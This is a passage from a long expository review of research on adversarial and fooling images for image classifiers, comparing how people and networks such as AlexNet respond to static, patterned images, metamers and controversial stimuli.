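His other objection still applies to the new design. Zhou and Firestone had predicted that these methods would produce some images that people can decipher and some that they can't, and anyone who sorts such a mixture will find both kinds. Firestone added that he and Zhou had not chosen their images, only used the ones that Nguyen and colleagues displayed. But those images were not a random sample either, and Nguyen and colleagues had printed some of them to show a likeness to real objects. Testing all five images for every label would give a fairer estimate of how common each kind is.

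The pre-study made it almost certain that the first set would do better than the second. It did not guarantee that the second would fall below chance, since people might still have preferred the network's label to a random one even for the least convincing of five images. So the experiment shows that agreement on one "tile roof" image is poor evidence of agreement on another. The critics go further, saying they found no support for the idea that networks represent even a few categories much as people do. This conclusion assumes that every fooling image for a label captures the same features. If AlexNet uses some features that people use and others that they don't, a search could reach high confidence with either kind, and AlexNet's category would partly overlap with the human one.

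### Fooling images made for a digit classifier

Zhou and Firestone had tested altered digits, but not the fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues made for LeNet, the digit classifier. The critics thought these images looked completely uninterpretable. The critics compared four kinds of image from the 2015 study, one for each combination of the two encodings and the two training collections, ImageNet and MNIST, with ten images of each kind. Participants saw all four kinds and chose from a fixed list of ten labels for each collection, so chance was 10%. The critics excluded two people for clicking too fast.

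Average agreement was 26% for the ImageNet images. For the MNIST images, it was 13.5% with indirect encoding, which was reliably above chance. With direct encoding, which produced dig​it images that look like static, agreement was 10.4% and not reliably above chance, even though LeNet had labeled those images with nearly 100% confidence.

Firestone pointed out that people had scored 13.5% on the patterned MNIST images, which is better than chance, although the critics had written that chance-level performance was straightforward to obtain with MNIST images. The critics replied that this was because people preferred certain digits. Of all the answers to the MNIST images, 16.8% were 0 and 14.3% were 1. To allow for this, the critics looked at only 16 of the 20 images, apparently leaving out those labelled 0 or 1, and agreement was 10.2%.

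This reply doesn't work. The ten images of each kind had ten different labels, so a person who clicked 0 every time would match one and score 10%. A fixed preference for certain digits can't raise the average above that. If 0 and 1 took 31% of the answers, the other eight digits would get about 8.6% each by chance, so 10.2% on the remaining images is no evidence of pure guessing. Firestone was right that people got some information from the patterned digits, but it was very little, about one extra match for every three people who saw all ten images.

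He also argued that one ImageNet picture did badly because the critics had used the label "lesser panda", a name many people don't know, instead of "red panda", ImageNet's alternative name for the same class. The critics answered that "cheetah", "golden retriever", "stopwatch" and "soccer ball" did badly too, and that anyone who knows what a panda is could rule out the alternatives. The second point is doubtful, since someone thinking of a black-and-white panda might well reject an image with a red patch in the middle. The critics' better answer was that if "red panda" would have succeeded because of the red patch, people would be guessing from colour, which is how the critics think people do the task.

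The chance-level result for static digits is solid, but Firestone argued that it is a side issue because researchers who compare networks to human vision usually mean networks trained on photographs, not MNIST.

### New static for ImageNet networks

For the fourth experiment, the critics therefore made their own static images for two networks trained on ImageNet, AlexNet and ResNet-18. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was more than 99% confident in a chosen label. The task was the same as in Zhou and Firestone's static experiment, except that people chose among three squares instead of eight.

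Agreement was at chance for both networks, and no single image was above chance. Firestone accepted this result and called it the paper's most interesting contribution. But he objected to the abstract's claim that it was "easy" to generate images with no agreement, because people had scored above chance in some part of each of the other three experiments. The critics replaced the phrase with one about "well-known methods". They still call making such images "straightforward" in the published introduction, which is fair for this experiment because the technique is standard.

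People did better than chance on all eight of Zhou and Firestone's squares, which look like coloured specks, as the gradient-made images do. The most obvious difference between the two sets is how they were made. The eight came from the 2015 evolutionary search, and Zhou and Firestone had noticed a small "object" near the middle of many of them. Gradient steps make small changes across the whole picture, so whatever produces the label may be faint beside the random values underneath. That would explain the different results, though neither paper tests it.

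The reviewers also asked how ResNet-18 would label the static squares made for AlexNet, and whether a second AlexNet, trained on other photographs of the same classes, would agree with the first. If a near-copy of AlexNet also performed at chance, people's failure would hardly show that human vision works differently. The critics agreed that this was an excellent point and ran a new experiment on patterned images, but they did not report how other networks label the static. The static may therefore reflect only quirks of AlexNet.

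### Images that fool ten networks

Zhou and Firestone had already proposed that transfer matters. They called their idea the "knowable noise" conjecture, and it has three conditions:

- the attack produces noise that a physical sensor, such as the eye, can detect;
- the image is robust and transfers to other systems;
- the system under attack recognises a wide range of images as accurately as people do.

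They conjecture that when all three conditions hold, the attack will tend to produce images that people judge to resemble the target class. In their December 2018 manuscript, Zhou and Firestone required only that the noise be "visible".

The critics' fifth experiment comes closest to testing this. Nguyen gave them 10,000 images from ten runs of his evolutionary search. They tested the images on ten ImageNet networks, including AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and selected 20 that at least nine networks gave the same label. The median confidence was 92.6%. These images transferred between networks far better than the typical patterned image of 2015, which often got a different label from a second network.

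As in the first experiment, one group of 100 saw random foils, this time from the labels of the other 19 images, and another group saw foils that fit. The critics chose the fitting foils more carefully than before. They had twenty other people write down three labels for each image, then used these answers to guide their choice of ImageNet labels, avoiding any that overlapped in meaning with the machine's.

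Agreement was well above chance with random foils, but slightly and reliably below chance with foils based on what people had written. According to *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, both levels were very similar to those in the first experiment, where the images had not been selected for transfer.

The critics also calculated how often a random pair would give the same answer in the group with fitting foils. Two networks agreed more than 90% of the time, and a network and a person about 10%. Two people agreed more often than a person and a network did. People therefore seem to see some of the same things in these images, and these often aren't what the networks' labels describe.

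The 10% is hard to reconcile with the other result. If scores varied about as much as in the first experiment, a *d* of 0.31 below chance means average agreement was about 21%. Nearly all the networks gave each image the same label, so a randomly chosen network should match a randomly chosen person about 20% of the time. The paper's description of the calculation doesn't explain the gap. Both figures are low, but comparing 90% with 10% probably overstates the contrast. Some of the contrast comes from the foils, which the researchers had based on other people's answers, so they were likely to attract votes.

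The experiment meets some of the conditions for testing the conjecture. The patterns are plainly visible, and they transfer. However, the paper reports no test of whether the images keep their labels after rotation or rescaling, which is part of what Zhou and Firestone mean by "robust". It is doubtful that the weaker networks meet the third condition, since AlexNet's first answer is wrong for roughly four in ten ImageNet photographs.

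The selection of images is a bigger problem. Before settling on the 20, the first author removed any that looked like real examples of the labelled class. This makes sense for a study of images that people can't recognise, but the conjecture predicts that transferable images will tend to look like their target class, so this step removed the images that fit the prediction most clearly. The paper does not give the number removed. If it was large, the discarded images were evidence for the conjecture.

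Even after the removal, people strongly preferred the machine's label to a random one, which fits the prediction that they would see a resemblance. The conjecture doesn't require the machine's label to be the best of all labels. But people agreed with the machine no more often on images selected for transfer between networks than on other images, which counts against the conjecture. If transfer depends on features people share, agreement should have been higher for the selected images. Firestone's published comments don't address this result because he wrote them before the experiment.

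The new static is not a clear counterexample. Without transfer figures, nobody can tell whether it meets the second condition. The wording of the first is open to dispute, because people can see the specks but may not see the pattern in them that produces the label.

### Does the eye miss the pattern?

Firestone's response to the static experiment was that the limits of human eyesight might explain the result. Zhou and Firestone had made the same argument in 2019 about photographs with tiny changes, such as a panda that a network labels a gibbon. A network receives exact pixel values, while a person sees them on a screen, through eyes with limited resolution and contrast sensitivity. If the pattern is lost on the way, the person never gets to compare it with their idea of a gibbon, so their failure to see one is not evidence of how people classify objects. The same applies to images whose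 pixel values are outside the range that a screen can show.

Zhou and Firestone also had a practical reason for thinking such images were a poor challenge to human-machine comparisons. Slightly rotating or resizing an image usually restores its original label, so the attack would rarely work through a camera.

In the review, Firestone wrote that the critics had considered and rightly rejected the acuity argument for patterned images, but had not done so for static. In reply to this comment, they said only that they were pleased he liked the experiment. The published paper does give two reasons why acuity can't be the main explanation.

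One of the critics' arguments is that the same algorithm produced some images with above-chance agreement and others with none. They see no reason why, in only the second group, networks would rely on features too faint for people to see. This argument is convincing for the patterned images it refers to, the best and worst examples for each label, whose stripes and shapes anyone can see. It doesn't apply to the new static images, which came from a different algorithm and never produced agreement.

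The other reason is that many attacks make changes people can easily see. Researchers have fooled networks by changing the colours of a photograph or turning an object to an unusual angle, yet people still name the object correctly. So at least some differences between people and networks must come from the features each one uses rather than from what the eye can detect. Acuity could still explain the failure on static.

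Firestone supported his reply with a study of brief viewing. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) matched the first stage of processing in several networks to that of the human visual system, then altered photographs to fool those networks simultaneously. The alterations influenced the labels people gave under time pressure. Firestone describes the attacks as looking "quite decipherable to humans", but the effect was smaller than this suggests. According to *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, people saw the pictures for about 70 milliseconds and their accuracy fell by less than 10%, while networks mislabelled the same pictures with high confidence.

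The study somewhat supports the acuity argument, because people did respond when the researchers took the eye into account. But the short exposure could also explain the result, since a person who has barely seen a dog may be swayed by something they would discount after a longer look.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), several of whom had worked on the 2018 study, tested both short and unlimited viewing in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In their brief-viewing experiment, 38 people chose between two labels, such as "dog" and "cat", for an altered photograph. As a control, the researchers added the same alteration upside down, which keeps its strength but mostly stops it from fooling networks. People made more errors with the real alterations, by an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points (*d* = 0.66). The alterations were fairly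 strong, at up to 32 steps on the 256-step brightness scale, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have hidden important parts of the picture.

The next three experiments avoided this problem. Participants looked at two nearly identical versions of one photograph for as long as they liked, then had to pick the one that looked more like a named class. Both pictures might show the same omelette, one altered to make networks answer "cat" and the other "truck". *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

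In all three experiments, each with nearly 400 participants, people chose the version that networks would choose more often than chance. They did so on average 53% to 55% of the time in one experiment and 55% to 57% in the other two. In the omelette design, the same pair of pictures appeared with both questions, and people's choices changed with the question, which a general difference in sharpness or distortion can't explain.

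The effect grew with the size of the alteration, but it appeared even when no pixel changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. At that size, *d* was between 0.18 and 0.20. People in the omelette design chose the predicted picture 52% of the time, while a network that the researchers had not used to make the alterations chose it 85.3% of the time.

These results rule out the strongest version of the acuity argument, in which changes this small never reach the brain. Some part of the pattern does, and it shifts people's choices in the direction the networks predict. The results don't show why the effect is so weak. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that inattention explains a little of the gap between people and networks, and that deeper differences explain the rest. People learn from a much richer world than a set of photographs, use their vision for many tasks, perceive scenes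 in three dimensions, and have brains with many feedback connections. The experiments don't separate these factors from the limits of the eye.

A further experiment in the same study suggests that the kind of pattern matters as well as its strength. The researchers altered photographs using two types of network. A convolutional network, like AlexNet, starts by analysing small neighbouring patches of an image, while a self-attention network can compare distant parts from the start. When people compared the two altered versions, they picked the self-attention version as closer to the target class 60 to 63% of the time (*d* = 0.91). Those alterations followed the edges in the photograph more closely. People may therefore respond most to changes that suggest a shape, which would make static less effective however good their eyesight was.

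All of this evidence comes from photographs, which, unlike static, already show something that a faint alteration can strengthen or weaken. The critics' static experiment could also have missed an influence as weak as the one in the omelette pictures. With 200 people choosing among three squares, an image would have to reach about 40% to be reliably above the 33.3% expected by chance. The average over all the images is more sensitive, but the critics calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if *d* was at least 0.18.

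A more direct test of the acuity reply would be to show people a finished square beside the random noise it started as, and ask whether they can tell the two apart. If they can't, even with the pixels enlarged, the pattern is probably too faint for them to see. If they can, but still match the squares to labels at chance, poor eyesight would no longer be a good explanation.

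## What do people see in noise when no label is offered?

A person who clicks "bagel" for AlexNet's golden blob may have recognised a bagel at once, noticed the likeness only after reading the word, or thought the blob looked like nothing on the list and picked the least bad answer. A forced choice can't distinguish these cases because the click is the same in each.

### Naming the images freely

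The most direct test of recognition is to show people an image and ask what it is, without offering any labels. Zhou and Firestone did not do this. Even in their "What is this?" task, people chose from 48 labels, and they concede that people probably couldn't have named most of the images without some idea of the options.

For the critique *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, 20 people were asked to give three names, in their own words, for each of 20 images. The names were used only to choose foils for the experiment on images that fool many networks, and the paper does not report how many of the up to 1,200 names matched the networks' label.

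The below-chance agreement with those foils suggests that the names that come to mind fit the images at least as well as the networks' labels do. It doesn't show how often people gave the networks' label unprompted, because the critics kept similar names out of the foils. Counting those cases among the 1,200 answers would also require a rule for near misses, such as "doughnut" for an image labelled "bagel".

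### What a label adds

Labels help people make sense of patterned fooling images, and also of two-tone pictures, or Mooney images, which are photographs reduced to solid black and white. A Mooney image can look like meaningless blotches until someone names the object or shows the original photograph, and then the object is hard to miss. Zhou and Firestone defend offering labels partly by making a comparison of this kind.

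The comparison is limited because a two-tone picture is made from a photograph, while a fooling image has no original. Someone who sees a cow in a two-tone picture of a cow has correctly identified what is there. With a fooling image, a viewer may see lava in an orange curve after hearing "volcano", but could see a lamp just as easily after hearing "table lamp". The fit between an image and its label is therefore weak evidence unless other labels fit less well.

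Forced choice controls for suggestion, because every label on the screen could equally suggest a likeness. If suggestion alone explained people's choices, they would have picked AlexNet's label over a random one half the time for the patterned images. They picked it 74% of the time, so many of those images must resemble what their labels describe more than they resemble most other things on the list.

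When shown static, people were more likely picking the least bad option, since a slight difference in tint would be enough to produce the 29% agreement. A "none of these" button would help distinguish a weak likeness from no likeness at all.

### Seeing faces that aren't there

Pareidolia is seeing a face or another familiar object where there is none, as in a cloud. Psychologists study it by asking people to look for a particular thing in pure noise. These experiments offer no list of labels, but they tell people what to look for, so they don't test unprompted recognition either.

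In *Faces in the mist*, Rieth, Lee and colleagues (2011) showed students images of random dark blobs for up to 0.6 seconds at a time and asked whether each one could contain a face. During the first two training blocks, half of the images had a real face blended in. The researchers then removed the faces without telling the students, who completed one more training block and then judged 480 images of blobs alone. Another group did the same with letters. The table gives the share of images without a face or letter in which students reported one.

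| Block | Real targets | Faces reported in noise | Letters reported in noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy training | In half of the images | 5% | 7% |
| Hard training | In half of the images | 6% | 10% |
| Last training block | None | 29% | 32% |
| Main experiment | None | 39% | 38% |

These figures exclude students who did badly in the easy training or who reported fewer than five targets in the main experiment. With everyone included, the main results were 32% for faces and 36% for letters.

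The students saw the same kind of noise throughout, so the rise from 6% to 39% must come mostly from a change in how they judged it. They rejected nearly all of the plain noise while real faces were included, but accepted much weaker likenesses once the faces were removed. The instructions encouraged this by telling them to report a face about half the time, and some may have said yes just to comply. But when questioned afterwards, the vast majority were convinced that some images in the main experiment had contained targets.

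People can also be fairly confident that they see something that isn't there. In *Expectation Cues and False Percepts Generate Stimulus-Specific Activity in Distinct Layers*, 25 people looked for gratings (patterns of parallel stripes). Half of the trials contained only noise, but participants guessed afterwards that only about 14% did. On 36% of the noise-only trials, they reported a grating with a confidence of at least 3 on a scale from 1 to 4. Their average confidence was 2.19 on trials without a grating and 2.49 on trials with one.

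So people, like AlexNet, can report objects in noise with some confidence. The participants had reason to expect a grating because they believed that most trials contained one. AlexNet's training was more extreme in this respect, since every photograph had a label from its list.

The number of faces people see in noise also depends on how coarse the noise is. In *Seeing Faces in Things* (2024), 16 people counted the faces they saw in 90 noise images, ten at each of nine levels of coarseness. The counts peaked at a certain coarseness, whichever random images a person got. Results from blobs may therefore not hold for static as fine as the robin square.

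### Averaging the noise that people accept

If people's answers depend on the noise, researchers can work out what those people were looking for. In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations* (Gosselin and Schyns, 2003), observers looked for the letter S in white noise, where each pixel varies independently. The noise never contained an S, but the observers firmly believed they saw one. In a second experiment, they believed they saw a smile on a face. According to Rieth and colleagues, the study's few dedicated observers took part in several sessions and received only verbal instructions about the target.

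The analysis sorts the noise images by the observer's answer, averages each pixel over the accepted images, and does the same for the rejected ones. In the simplest version, the result is the difference between the two averages:

$$c = \bar{n}_{\text{yes}} - \bar{n}_{\text{no}}$$

Here *n̄* with the subscript "yes" is the average accepted image, *n̄* with the subscript "no" is the average rejected image, and *c* is called the classification image.

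Suppose each pixel is either black (+1) or white (−1), and an observer accepts 5,000 of 10,000 images. A pixel on the path of the imagined S might be black in 52% of the accepted images and 48% of the rejected ones. Its average would then be +0.04 in the accepted images and −0.04 in the rejected ones, a difference of 0.08. A pixel that the observer ignores is black about half the time in both groups, so its difference varies from zero only by chance, typically by about 0.02. The S therefore stands out. With only 400 images, the chance variation would be about 0.1, which would hide the S.

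The method works even if no single image looks much like an S, as long as the observer says yes slightly more often when the random specks happen to fit the letter. The classification image is an estimate of the template that the observer compared with the noise.

The method works badly if the target can be anywhere. When Rieth and colleagues combined the answers of 173 students who had looked for faces, they got scattered dark patches with no obvious face. They then gave a new group images with an oval marking where the face should be, and the combined answers showed a rough pattern of eyes, nose and mouth. They suggest that the first group saw faces in different places, so the features blurred together in the average. They could not rule out that each student had a favourite place to look.

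### Templates for cars and fire hydrants

White noise almost never looks like a car, so finding a template for a car this way would take a huge number of trials. In *Learning visual biases from human imagination*, Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues (2014) used random image features instead of random pixels. Features are the long list of numbers that a network trained on ImageNet computes from a photograph before it chooses a label. The researchers generated 150,000 random lists and used an algorithm to turn each one into a picture. The pictures still looked like noise, but they had blurry shapes and patches of colour.

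Online workers said whether they saw a given object, such as a car, in each picture. The researchers averaged the feature lists behind the pictures where workers saw the object, subtracted the average for the rest, and turned the result into an image. The image for "car" shows a vehicle-like shape on a dark road beneath a lighter sky. The one for "fire hydrant" is red, with an arm on each side.

The blurry style of these templates comes partly from the network's features and the algorithm that draws them. The car itself must come from the workers' answers, because random answers would have left a difference close to zero. The researchers also made templates using HOG, a hand-designed set of features that doesn't depend on training photographs.

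To test whether the templates were useful, Vondrick and colleagues used them to search real photographs. They scored each search by average precision, which is higher when more of the top-ranked photographs contain the object. With the network's features, the template for "television" scored 23.8 (chance was 2.6), "fire hydrant" scored 5.9 (chance 0.3), and "bottle" scored only 6.0 (chance 4.5).

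The templates' errors show how simple they are. The "fire hydrant" template often picked out people in red clothes, and the "bottle" template wrongly favoured blue objects. When workers looked for a sports ball, those in India produced a reddish template and those in the United States an orange or brown one. The researchers suspect that the first group had cricket balls in mind and the second had basketballs and American footballs in mind. People probably also use colour and rough outline to match fooling images to labels, and here they picked out these cues by themselves once they knew what to look for.

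*Capturing human category representations by sampling in deep feature spaces* (2018) describes a better way to find such templates than averaging noise. People's choices between images steer a search through a network's features. When shown templates from both methods, people strongly preferred those from the search, even when the averaging method had used twice as many trials.

### Averaging the noise that networks accept

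The same procedure works on a classifier. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, ran a million white-noise images through a network trained on MNIST and averaged the ones it assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 are easy to read as digits, which suggests that networks of this type may pick out features the way human vision does.

Borji and Lin's other results make this doubtful. The averages for a network trained on CIFAR-10 did not resemble the classes, possibly because the objects in CIFAR-10 vary in size and position much more than MNIST digits do. The oval solved this problem for faces, so a shapeless average doesn't prove that a network lacks a human-like template. A readable average isn't strong evidence of one either, because the patterns that carry the most information about the label are not necessarily the ones that people can read. When Borji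 and Lin classified real digits by comparing them with the digit network's averages, they got 25.8% right. With averages from a much simpler classifier, which don't look like digits at all, they got 47.6% right.

Generating random images is a poor way to find noise that ImageNet networks will assign to each label. Borji and Lin tried a million small images of noise with some structure added. ResNet-152 never used 564 of its 1,000 labels, and GoogLeNet gave every image the same label, so networks trained on the same photographs can evidently treat noise very differently.

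In *Superstitious perception in humans and convolutional neural networks*, Laflamme (2017) gave people and AlexNet the same noise images and the same target to find. AlexNet's classification images were similar to people's, but its answers were more consistent. A later analysis by Laflamme and Enns (2019), *Superstitious Perception*, compared people who actively searched for the target with people who waited passively for it to appear. Only the passive group said yes more often when the noise contained more evidence of the target, and the network's answers were closer to theirs than to the active group's. The active group seems to have relied more on their mental image of the target than on the noise they were shown.

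These similarities don't explain why networks confidently label static that people can't read. An average shows which pixels make a label slightly more likely across ordinary noise. A search for a fooling image looks for one rare combination of pixels that raises the label's score as far as possible, and that combination need not look like the average. LeNet, another MNIST network, confidently labels static that people match to its digits no better than chance. A network could have digit-shaped averages and still be fooled by images found this way.

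### Looking like a thing and looking to be one

Zhou and Firestone think that people and classifiers differ partly in the answers available to them. People distinguish between an image that looks like something and one that looks to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. A snakeskin shoe has some of the features of a snake, but nobody thinks it is a snake, and a rubber duck looks like a duck without being mistaken for one. In the same way, they argue, the golden blob does look like a bagel, at least more than it looks like a baseball or a roof. It just doesn't look to be a bagel. AlexNet can only pick the best label, and they add, "Perhaps CNNs would agree, if they could." (CNNs are convolutional networks, such as AlexNet.)

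Softmax can hide how much the snakeskin shoe looks like a snake. Suppose a network gives the shoe a logit of 15 for "shoe", 10 for "snake" and 0 for each of the other 998 labels. Its confidence is 99.3% for "shoe" and 0.7% for "snake". The logits reflect a strong likeness to a snake, but the percentages suggest only a small chance that the object is a snake. Reading the logits directly would recover the likeness, but it wouldn't distinguish a shoe that looks like a snake from a poor photograph of a real snake, which could also get a snake logit of 10.

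A classifier with two outputs could come closer to the human answer. One output would give the best label, as now, and the other would estimate whether the image shows any real object from the list. The golden blob might then get 99% for "bagel" and 2% for "real object". The extra class that Nguyen and colleagues added for fooling images is less informative, because it shares the same 100% with "bagel". Its success on ImageNet suggests, though, that a network can learn to separate many such patterns from photographs if its training includes both.

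That result doesn't show that the original AlexNet already represented the difference but had no output for it. ImageNet gives each photograph one label and doesn't record what else the object resembles, so AlexNet was trained to distinguish bagels from pretzels, but not from things that only look like bagels. Zhou and Firestone's participants had no way to express this distinction either. Asking people what each image looks most like, and whether it appears to be a real example of that object, would show how often they saw a resemblance without mistaking the image for the object.

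## Do later networks still accept images that people cannot recognise?

Most human studies so far have used images that fooled AlexNet. Later networks make fewer mistakes on photographs, but Gupta and colleagues found that newer ones still confidently label specks on a black background. Researchers have also developed stricter tests than a single wrong label. One uses images that a network processes almost exactly as it does a photograph. Another uses images to which two networks confidently give different labels.

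### Images that match a photograph inside the network

A model metamer is a synthetic image that produces nearly the same activity as a particular photograph at a chosen stage (a layer or block of layers) of a network. This is a much stricter requirement than the one for a fooling image, which only needs a high softmax share for a label such as "robin". The term "metamer" comes from research on human perception, where it refers to physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of light, that people can't tell apart.

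Different images can produce the same activity because networks discard information. Suppose a stage adds two pixel values. 3 and 5 give 8, and so do 1 and 7. Later stages receive only the 8, so they can't distinguish the two pairs. Some of this loss is useful, since a bird should get the same label in bright light and in shade. If a network discards only what people also ignore when they recognise objects, then people should recognise a metamer of a bird photograph as a bird, even if it looks different from the original.

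Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether people do. They started with random noise and followed the gradient. If *A* is the list of activity values for the photograph and *A*′ is the list for the synthetic image, the procedure makes this fraction as small as possible:

$$\frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}$$

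The double bars stand for the size of a list, the square root of the sum of its squared values. After 24,000 steps, the two lists were usually almost identical. A close match at one stage produces a match at every later stage, including the last, so the network gives the metamer the same label as the photograph. The network's responses to the two images can still differ at earlier stages.

The photographs came from 16 categories, such as bear, knife and truck, with 25 in each. Participants saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by a patch of noise, and then clicked one of 16 icons, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people identified 88.8% of unaltered photographs correctly, and the online participants did at least as well.

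People recognised metamers matched at early stages, which look much like the original photographs. Recognition fell for metamers matched at later stages and was close to chance for those matched at the last ones. This happened with all ten standard networks that Feather and colleagues tested first, including five trained on larger collections of images. Many of the late-stage metamers look like noise. People's answers to them had no reliable pattern, so the participants did not share wrong impressions.

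Zhou and Firestone's participants did better with static, but they could look for as long as they liked and had photographs to compare it with. The short exposure may have made the metamers harder to recognise, though people had little trouble with photographs under the same conditions.

### Labels are only part of the problem

Softmax and the lack of a "none of these" label help explain AlexNet's confidence in static. But Feather and colleagues found the same mismatch with human perception in four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels to respond similarly to different views of one picture, such as two crops of it. People recognised these networks' late-stage metamers at close to chance level too. Adding a "none of these" label therefore wouldn't be enough to make a network discard the same information as people.

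Feather and colleagues found that metamers were no easier to recognise when they came from networks trained on photographs repainted in various styles. Repainting makes texture a less useful guide to the label, and other researchers had suggested that networks rely too much on texture and too little on shape. Similarly, when metamers from networks trained to recognise spoken words were matched at a late stage, listeners could seldom identify the word.

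Other networks, like people, generally failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet network. Across 219 stages of the visual networks, people tended to recognise the metamers that other networks recognised. Each network ignores some differences that other networks respond to, so the mismatch isn't simply between machines and people. By contrast, a second network gave the patterned images of 2015 the same label as the first far more often than chance.

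People might have similar individual quirks, in which case one person's metamers could look like noise to another. Nobody can test this directly, because making a metamer for a system requires detailed access to that system's activity. Feather and colleagues reply that some changes to a network's training or design greatly reduce its quirks, so a recognition system doesn't have to have so many. This holds for networks, but it leaves open how many quirks people have.

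*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late-stage metamers of single networks are unrecognisable. But metamers can look natural and recognisable when they are matched to several networks, by switching between the networks every few steps. This may be because an image that has to match several networks can't depend on the quirks of just one.

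This fits Zhou and Firestone's conjecture that people can make sense of images that transfer between networks. It seems to conflict with the critics' experiment, in which people did no better on images that fooled at least nine of ten networks, but those images met a much weaker requirement. They only had to get the same label from the networks, while a metamer for several networks has to reproduce the activity a photograph produces in each one.

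The search method also affects how recognisable the images are. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compared late-stage metamers with images from a gradient-free search, which also looks for changes that a network is insensitive to. The images from this search were farther from the original photographs than the metamers were, yet other networks recognised them much more accurately. This comparison tested only networks, so it doesn't show what people would see.

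A network may therefore treat both recognisable and unrecognisable images as equivalent to the same photograph. This doesn't undermine the metamer test, because a network that ignored only what people ignore would have no unrecognisable metamers. Even a few are evidence of a mismatch between the network and people. But they don't show what share of the images that the network treats as equivalent would look like noise to people.

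### Images on which two classifiers disagree

Metamers test one network at a time. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, compared classifiers as models of human vision by making images that one classifier confidently labels as one thing and another confidently labels as something else. Any answer a person gives then counts against at least one of the two. Ordinary test images are much less useful for this because good classifiers agree on most of them.

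Suppose classifier *A* should see a 7 but no 3, and classifier *B* a 3 but no 7. The score for an image *x* is the smallest of four numbers:

$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(7),\; 1-p_A(3),\; p_B(3),\; 1-p_B(7)\,\}$$

Here *p*_A(7) is the probability classifier *A* assigns to a 7 being present. If *A* gives 90% to 7 and 5% to 3, while *B* gives 80% to 3 and 10% to 7, the four numbers are 0.90, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90. The score is the smallest of these, 0.80, which is above the 0.75 that Golan and colleagues required. They started from random noise and adjusted the image along the gradient of this score to raise it.

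Their method avoids two problems with earlier comparisons. They replaced softmax with a separate probability for each label, so a classifier could give every label a low value. Participants also rated each label separately, on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%, so a person who saw nothing in an image could give every label zero. The forced choices in earlier studies didn't allow this.

| | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
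|---|---|---|
| Classifiers compared | 9 | 7 |
| Participants | 30 | 60, in two groups |
| Controversial images | 720 | 420 for each group |
| Ordinary images | 100 | 60 for each group |
| Best match to people overall | A generative classifier | A classifier with both kinds of training |
| Best match on ordinary images | Discriminative classifiers | A discriminative network first trained on ImageNet |

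When both classifiers were ordinary discriminative networks, the images usually looked meaningless to people, even though one network confidently classified an image as a 7 and the other as a 3. Both classifications then differed from what people saw. One of the digit networks had also been trained on a variety of images without digits, but it still detected digits in patterns that people couldn't read. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues found that adding a class for fooling images didn't protect their MNIST network.

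The digit classifier that best predicted people's ratings was generative. It had a separate model for each digit and calculated how well each model accounted for the image. For photographs, the best predictor was a classifier that had learned both to label images and to give higher probability to images like those in its training set. These results support Nguyen and colleagues' expectation that generative models would be harder to fool, though both tasks were much simpler than ImageNet.

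But generative training did not reproduce human judgement. For both tasks, other participants' average ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any classifier did. The generative digit classifier was also worse than the discriminative ones at predicting people's ratings of ordinary digits, and its method reportedly doesn't scale even to CIFAR-10. On the controversial photographs alone, the best classifier did not predict people's ratings significantly better than two networks trained partly on deliberately altered images.

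### Training on altered images

The usual way to make a network harder to fool is adversarial training, which adds an attack to every step of training. For each photograph, an algorithm first looks for the small change that most increases the penalty for the correct label. It then adjusts the weights so that the altered photograph gets the correct label anyway. If *x* is the photograph, *y* its label, δ (delta) the change, Δ the set of changes allowed, *L* the penalty and θ (theta) the weights, the aim is

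$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

Ordinary training leaves out the "max" and uses the unaltered photograph. The attack has to be repeated throughout training because the most damaging change to the photograph depends on the network's current weights.

This training discourages a network from using what Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features. Small changes to a photograph can reverse these features, so a network that relies on them will get many altered photographs wrong. The network has to rely instead on features that differ more between classes. To raise its score for "cat", a search has to change those features, and people are more likely to notice.

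In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) changed a starting image to raise an adversarially trained ResNet-50's score for a label, much as researchers make gradient-based fooling images. The resulting images had recognisable features of the labelled class. The same method could turn a horse into a zebra or a sketch into something like a photograph.

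This method had some help from its starting images, which Santurkar and colleagues drew at random from a simple statistical description of each class, including its average image and the way its pixels vary together. A starting image for "robin" could therefore already have typical colours in typical places. Their main numerical measure of quality, the Inception Score, also depends on another network's confident labels rather than on people's judgements. Their ImageNet images scored 259.0 on this measure, ahead of 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. On a second measure, for which lower is better, they did worse than BigGAN, scoring 36.0 to its 7.4. The researchers suggest that their images do well on the first measure partly because they are adversarial images, which tend to work on other networks too.

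### Asking people about the new images

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested images of this kind on 119 people. Each picture appeared for 0.2 seconds, and participants then chose among nine categories, including dog, frog, bird and crab, so random guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

The researchers altered photographs using an ordinary ResNet-50 and several adversarially trained versions. They kept each altered photograph within a distance of 30 from the original, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all colour values. Spread evenly, a change of 30 would shift each colour value by about 8% of its range, or 20 steps out of 256. People could often see such changes, but they were small compared with the typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs.

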